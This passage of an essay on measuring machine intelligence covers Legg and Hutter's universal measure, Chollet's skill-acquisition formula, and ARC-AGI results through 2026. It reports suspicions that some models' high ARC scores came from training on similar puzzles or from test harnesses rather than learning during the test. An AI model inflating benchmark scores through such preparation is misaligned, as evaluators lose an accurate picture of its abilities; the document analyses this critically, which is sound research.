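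Comparing agents by their worst scores doesn't help either. In the cold room with two wirings, the person's worst score is 7 and the original thermostat's is 0, so she ranks higher whatever p is. But over all computable environments, every agent's worst score is 0, because one of those environments gives no reward whatever the agent does.

We could also judge an agent by how well it does in the long run. Leike and Hutter mention an agent, designed by Tor Lattimore, that explores deliberately. In every computable environment, the average gap between what it can expect to achieve and the best it could still achieve shrinks toward zero, whichever machine its prior is based on. But the agent has to try some actions that it knows are likely to be extremely harmful. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap, where nothing it does makes any difference and its choices are therefore as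 good as any others.

In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Samuel Alexander compares two agents by an election in which each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward there. Because there are infinitely many voters, the election needs a rule for which groups of voters win. Some rules never let a finite group decide, so the simplest environments no longer have extra influence. However, different rules can elect different agents, and mathematicians have proved that nobody can write down an explicit example of a rule that never lets a finite group decide. Alexander accepts that the result depends on the rule. He thinks that when a concept must depend on an arbitrary choice, its definition should leave that choice open as a setting. Legg and Hutter instead wanted a single definition without settings.

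### Whether natural machines behave sensibly

Defenders of the universal measure usually argue that nobody would choose a reference machine on which the program "1" runs chess. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can change how agents rank. They suggest limiting the machine's complexity, and expect switching between simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents.

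Legg and Veness tested this defence with their AIQ test. They changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape, reversed the order of the observation and the reward, and allowed longer computations, and the results kept the same general pattern. But these were small changes to a single machine. They call the dependence on the machine "perhaps the most worrying potential problem" with the measure, and admit that their experiments supply only one data point. Their case is slightly stronger because this was the first machine they tried, but Vadinský's later finding that the test is sensitive to the choice of machine weakens it.

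Defining a natural machine is also hard. One proposal is to require short translators in both directions between the chosen machine and a standard one. This would exclude the chess machine, because a translator that lets the standard machine imitate it has to contain the rules of chess. But it might not exclude a dogmatic machine. According to Leike and Hutter, a dogmatic machine that keeps AIXI following a given policy whenever it expects more than 0.01 from it needs only about seven extra bits to run ordinary programs. The translator in the other direction could also be short, because its length depends mainly on the standard machine, the policy and the threshold, and "do nothing" is a very short policy. Someone would still have to choose the standard machine.

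Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by taking every machine into account. His method was like moving at random from machine to machine, going more often to those that the current one can imitate with a short translator. The share of time spent at each machine was meant to measure how natural it is, but these shares don't settle at fixed values, so the method gives no answer.

The alternative is to choose a machine that suits our world. Legg and Veness explain that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments built from lists, and one resembling Prolog, a logic-based language, to environments with logical rules. A very simple machine gives more weight to abstract puzzles like those in IQ tests. A complex machine could include three-dimensional space and basic physics, so that each challenge was about as likely in the test as in real life. Hibbard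 similarly recommends an ordinary programming language that handles numbers, because numbers describe much of the physical world.

These are sensible suggestions, but they lose part of what Legg and Hutter wanted. Selecting a machine because it makes real-world problems common is a choice of scope, expressed as a programming language instead of a list of tasks.

### Why Chollet has to match built-in knowledge

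A measure of learning on a single task doesn't need the weighting prior, but it has to account for what each learner knew at the start. Because that knowledge is usually impractical to measure in full, Chollet prefers to compare systems that start with similar knowledge. He recommends designing a test around a fixed list of what test-takers are allowed to know beforehand. Systems that know much more shouldn't take the test, and those that know less will be at a disadvantage.

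Chollet wants to compare machines with people, so his list has to match what people bring with them. He leaves out reflexes, such as a baby's grip on a finger, because they are too specific to matter unless someone is building an artificial body. For inborn knowledge about the world, he relies on a theory from developmental psychology called Core Knowledge, which has four parts:

- **Objects.** People expect an object to move as one connected whole, to go on existing, and to affect other objects only by touching them.
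- **Agents.** They expect some things to have goals and to pursue them efficiently. If one shape keeps following another, we may see a chase.
- **Number.** They can represent small numbers and compare, add and subtract them, whether they see the items or hear them.
- **Geometry.** They have a sense of distance and direction, and of whether one thing is inside another.

Chollet argues that the list of innate priors should be short, because evolution passes on information very slowly, and only if it affects survival and stays true for a very long time. What people inherit should therefore be ancient, and he says that other primates share much of it. A test based on this list has to avoid words, arrows, pictures of cats and anything else that people learn about during their lives. It should also avoid tasks that people may have practised, such as chess. Ordinary intelligence tests rely on many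 unstated assumptions about what people already know.

He admits that psychologists are not certain what infants know at birth, and says the test should change as they find out more. But a comparison between an adult and a machine depends on whether the machine has equally useful knowledge when the test begins. It hardly matters whether the adult was born expecting objects to persist or learned it in her first year.

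### What goes wrong if the match is poor

Suppose a tester writes puzzles about falling blocks, and the shortest adequate solution is 1,000 bits long. A person starts with 500 of those bits, because she has watched things fall all her life, and a machine starts with 200. The tester wrongly believes that both start with 200. The person needs another 300 bits from the examples and works out the last 200. The machine needs 400 from the examples and works out the other 400.

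| Learner | Built-in knowledge | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, as the tester sees her | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Person, in fact | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Machine | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.67 |

The tester ranks the person first because she needed less experience, but the machine ranks first by a wide margin under the full formula because it had much less to build on. The same mistake of ignoring priors can also favour a machine, as when a tester ignores what a language model learned in pretraining.

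A poor match can also hide why a system fails. A machine with no concept of an object may do badly on every puzzle in the test, and its score won't show whether it learns slowly or just lacks knowledge that a baby has. Chollet recommends that developers build Core Knowledge into their systems. This would make the comparison fairer, but only if they can program in an infant's expectations without adding others or leaving any out.

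### Weights and costs

A scope and a weighting prior have the same place in the arithmetic. Whoever uses either one multiplies the result in each environment by a number and adds up the products:

total = Σ weight × result

Suppose the two wirings in the cold room are equally likely, but warmth matters four times as much in houses with the original wiring because frail people live there. The thermostat's total is 0.5 × 4 × 9, or 18. The person's is 0.5 × 4 × 7 + 0.5 × 1 × 7, or 17.5. The thermostat's total is higher by the same proportion as when both kinds of house mattered equally and p was 0.8, because in both cases the original wiring counts four times as much as the other. We can't tell from the totals alone whether someone thought a wiring was likely or important.

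The reasons for the weights can still be different. If p is meant to be the share of houses with the original wiring, a survey can show that it is wrong, but no survey can show that the company cares too much about frail tenants. Legg and Hutter's weights represent neither how often environments occur nor what anyone needs.

In Chollet's formula, built-in knowledge lowers a system's score on each task before the tasks are weighted. Task weights cannot replace this penalty, because without it a hard-coded system and a learner with the same skill at every task would tie under any weights.

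A definition can be relative to several of these things at once. Chollet's depends on the values in the scope, on a measure of built-in knowledge, and on the reference machine that measures program lengths. The choices have different costs:

| | Chosen scope | Weighting prior over all environments | Measure of built-in knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone must choose | The tasks and the value of each | The reference machine | What counts as knowledge, when to start measuring, and the reference machine |
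| How someone could abuse the choice | By picking tasks that suit one system | By picking a machine that has short programs for the environments where one system does well | By leaving out knowledge that a system already has |
| Whether it can compare unlike systems | Yes, if they can all attempt the tasks | Yes in principle, if they can receive observations and rewards and respond | In principle, but in practice only if they start with similar knowledge |
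| Whether anyone can measure the result | Yes, by running the tasks | Only approximately, by sampling programs | Only roughly, or by matching the systems |

A biased scope is the easiest of these abuses to detect. If a test contains three tunes and one route, anyone who cares more about routes can see the problem and recalculate. Few people could tell from a programming language's rules which environments it favours. But developers can also prepare for a published list of tasks more easily than for a random sample of programs, by building in the answers. A tester who chooses a scope to avoid arguments about reference machines may therefore have to worry more about built-in knowledge.

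Neither kind of prior is necessary for every definition. To judge decisions in one room whose wiring we know, we need only a goal and a score. To compare systems across many environments, we need to weight the environments whenever each system does better in some of them, though for a short list of tasks the weights can just be how much we value each task. Leike and Hutter's results rule out any useful ranking over all computable environments that doesn't depend on the weights. We have to account for built-in knowledge only if we want to credit a system for what it learned or worked out.

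Testers can often say what a ranking depends on without settling the exact prior. For the cold room, they can say that the thermostat ranks above the person if more than 78% of houses have the original wiring. They can do the same for built-in knowledge in the puzzles about falling blocks. Suppose the person still needs 300 bits from the examples and works out whatever she didn't already know. The machine then ranks above her if she started with more than 300 of the 1,000 bits, so testers can rank the machine first even if they can't tell whether she started with 450 or 550.

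## What tests built to measure skill acquisition have found

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test, along with his definition of intelligence in 2019. Its puzzles require only Core Knowledge, such as the expectation that objects persist. He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions on the test and has released two harder versions. AI systems' scores have risen from very low to very high, but it is unclear whether the systems learn the tasks efficiently or come to them well prepared.

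### Puzzles made of coloured grids

A task in the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows about three pairs of grids. Each grid is up to 30 cells wide and 30 high, and each cell has one of ten colours. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. For example, the first grids might contain green outlines, and the second grids the same outlines filled in with yellow. The test-taker then gets a new grid with different outlines and has to produce the filled version.

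This format controls several parts of Chollet's formula. Every test-taker gets the same few examples, so a slow learner can't compensate by studying thousands more during the test. Answers are either right or wrong, which fixes the required skill. Each task is different, and official scores come from tasks that developers have not seen, so stored answers are of little use. That should keep generalization difficulty above zero, although nobody calculates it.

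The test has much less control over built-in knowledge. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains that the tasks require only Core Knowledge so that people and machines start "on a comparable footing". But a system can still use other knowledge that its developers built in. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by brute force, searching through combinations of operations that people had written by hand. The score included no penalty for this built-in knowledge.

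ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as the first version but needs more steps of reasoning. People take about five minutes on a typical task, up from 30 seconds. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, and ARC Prize reported 24% for the best entry in that year's competition. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 92.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

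The foundation doubts that these scores came only from learning during the test. ARC tasks store colours as numbers. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that when testers gave some of these tasks to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly took 3 to be green and 6 to be magenta, although the instructions did not mention ARC or say which number meant which colour. The model's training data evidently included ARC material. That alone doesn't show how much the material helped, since ARC's public tasks had been online for years.

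A developer could also prepare a model much more thoroughly. The paper describes a loop in which a model invents similar puzzles, solves them, checks the answers and trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these puzzles, a hidden puzzle may be so similar to one in training that the model has little left to learn. The foundation believes this has happened with both versions, deliberately or not.

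### Games without instructions

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, she can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells her what the keys do or how to win, so she has to find out by trying things, as in the cold room with its unlabelled buttons. The puzzles in the earlier versions gave test-takers all the information at once, so they had the weakness that Legg and Hutter saw in the C-test, where the person taking it only watches.

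The designers used program length to check that the games differed enough. Suppose two games each take a 1,000-line program to solve. If a single program of 1,000 lines or fewer could solve both, the designers would consider the games too similar. This is a rough, practical measure related to generalization difficulty, but it compares the games with each other rather than with what an AI system was trained on.

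The foundation published 25 of the games and kept 110 hidden. Half of those are for testing companies' models, and half are for competitions. The hidden games are harder and mostly work in different ways, so practising on the public games should help less.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48%.

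### How the score depends on the number of actions

For each level that an AI system completes, the scoring rule in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper compares its actions with a person's:

level score = (person's actions / AI system's actions)²

To get the person's figure, the foundation ranks everyone who completed the level by how few actions they used and takes the upper median, which is third place out of four or five. If that person needed 20 actions and the system needs 40, it scores 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 4%, and beyond that point the testers stop it to save money. The paper limits a level's score to 115% so that one lucky shortcut can't distort the result. (The formula it prints applies the limit before squaring, which would allow about 132%.)

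Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. A system that plays the first four as efficiently as the person but can't finish the fifth gets 10/15, or 67%. One that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%. The final score is the average over all the games, so a score of 25% doesn't mean the system solved a quarter of them.

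*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the foundation's earlier competition, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. The two are related, because a player who tries fewer things sees less of the game before solving it. But the action count also includes the moves a player needs after learning the rules, so the score can change even when the amount of exploration doesn't. Suppose a person explores for 10 actions and an AI system for 20. If the level then takes another 30 moves, the totals are 40 and 50, and the system scores 64%. If it takes only 5 more, the totals are 15 and 25, and the system scores 36%.

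### Scores from March to September 2026

At the release of ARC-AGI-3, The Decoder reported a best score of 0.37%, under a version of the rule that gave no credit for beating the person. The foundation revised the scores in April, which made the best one 0.50%. GPT-5.5 managed only 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores on the hidden games then rose quickly:

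| Release or test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

In July, the newsletter writer Alberto found it striking in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on both earlier versions but only 7.8% on this one. A system that had become good at learning new tasks should have done better, but the gap was partly due to how the foundation ran the test.

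### What the gap between the two harnesses shows

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. A language model retains nothing between requests, so the harness also determines what information from earlier moves it receives. OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, keeping only recent moves and short notes. Once the record grew too long, the harness dropped the oldest moves too.

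OpenAI changed the harness to keep the model's reasoning and to summarize old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Chollet accepted the change in principle. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rules out software built for the test or containing knowledge about its format, but allows general settings available to every customer.

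The foundation now reports results from two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model provider's own methods to preserve hidden reasoning and shorten long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores at each reasoning setting. Its best score with the Standard harness was 62.7%, at the highest setting, but with the Provider Adapter it scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none".

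This gap doesn't show that the software supplied the skill, because the trained model is the same in both cases and the Provider Adapter only preserves what the model had already worked out about a game. Using the Standard harness is more like solving a puzzle while losing your train of thought after every move, with only a notepad to help. The Provider Adapter gives the fairer comparison with people, who keep their memories during the test, while the Standard harness gives the fairer comparison between companies because every model gets the same interface.

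Much early coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the two scores came from different harnesses and that TNW's own launch story made the same mistake. The like-for-like rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%. Better memory can't explain all of Astra's success, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with similar help on easier games.

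Other harnesses do supply skill. Researchers at Duke University developed one using a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. The software company Agno reports that a small Gemini model scored 37% on its own and 96% with notes that GPT-5.6 had written. Those notes are built-in knowledge by Chollet's definition, so the score rose without the small model becoming a better learner.

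### Whether Astra learned the games or came prepared

The best evidence that Astra learns efficiently is how few actions it needed on hidden games. At the highest reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. A system that tried moves blindly would have needed far more. ARC Prize also studied recordings of Astra's play and found that it wrote itself notes about where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next, in a shorthand it invented as it played.

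The main evidence for preparation comes from Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder reports that its gain over the earlier Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game built from common elements, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. It scored below Opus 4.8 in another game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, though the test can't establish what data Anthropic used.

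Opus 5 had not played yet, so it can't have learned those rules from playing. It could have inferred them from the opening screen, but only if it already had a good idea of how such games usually work. This kind of preparation raises the ARC-AGI-3 score because it saves actions.

Chollet's formula would distinguish between the two explanations if anyone could measure its terms. Suppose two systems each get 0.1 of a game's solution from playing it, so experience is 0.1 for both. One started with 0.1 of the solution and worked out the remaining 0.8, so it scores 0.8/(0.1 + 0.1), or 4. The other started with 0.8 and worked out 0.1, so it scores 0.1/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.11. ARC-AGI-3 would give them the same score if both used the same number of actions.

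A low score can be ambiguous too. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, determines performance on ARC-AGI-3. Models usually receive the screen as rows of numbers, which may put them at a disadvantage, like a rat tested with colours instead of smells. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper denies that perception is the limiting factor, because Opus 4.6 reached 97.1% on one game in the same format. But Opus 4.6 was using the Duke harness, which may have helped it interpret the numbers.

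### Why the foundation does not call Astra AGI

The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC-AGI-3 tests a small part of that range. The foundation notes that the games have fixed goals and that the same action in the same situation always has the same result, which is often untrue outside a game. It says it made clear at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. If so, it did not change its standard after a machine had met it, as McCorduck accused earlier critics of doing.

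Action counts also leave out money and energy. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. These amounts don't affect Astra's standing under Chollet's formula, which counts only information, but someone who includes money or energy in the definition could reasonably say that people are still more efficient.

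### An experiment that controlled what the networks had seen

People outside OpenAI can't check what Astra was trained on. Gangloff and Hůla avoided this problem in their October 2026 study by training small networks from scratch on their Sudoku-like grids, so they knew every rule in each network's training data. Their main training set contained a million puzzles from 500 combinations of rules.

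The networks were then tested on increasingly unfamiliar puzzles. The first test used new puzzles with combinations of rules from training, and the second used new combinations of familiar rules. The third used puzzles that mixed two groups of rules that had been kept separate in training. The last test included a rule that was missing from training.

The researchers left some rules out of the networks' training but kept the parts of those rules in other rules. One rule might be that each number in the second column is three more than its neighbour in the first, starting again at 1 after 6. This rule has a type (a link), a direction (columns), a position and an amount. One version of the training included links between rows but none between columns. Another also included links between columns other than the missing ones. Both versions had the same missing rules and test puzzles.

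These are the percentages of puzzles that the networks solved, depending on what they were told about the rules:

| Test | Nothing | A description | Two solved grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar combination | 60.5 | 99.2 | 95.2 |
| New combination | 65.4 | 98.5 | 95.4 |
| Rules from separate groups | 63.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 |
| Missing rule, no column links in training | 52.1 | 34.6 | 65.0 |
| Missing rule, other column links in training | 56.7 | 79.0 | 90.8 |

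The networks given two solved grids improved from 65.0% to 90.8% on the missing rules because their training had included similar rules. Their design and learning method had not changed. The second set of networks started with more relevant knowledge, but someone who saw only the test results could easily conclude that they had a better way of learning new rules.

Networks given a description were less accurate (34.6%) than networks given no information (52.1%) when they had never seen a link between columns. Gangloff and Hůla suggest that the networks given descriptions had come to depend on them and had never practised working out rules from a partly filled grid. Accuracy rose to 58.8% when the researchers hid the description for half of the training examples.

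The experiment shows that preparation can look like fast learning. But it used only one kind of network, with about a million parameters, and no language models, so it doesn't show how much of Astra's score came from preparation. OpenAI could find out by training a second copy of Astra without any similar games and seeing how far its score fell.
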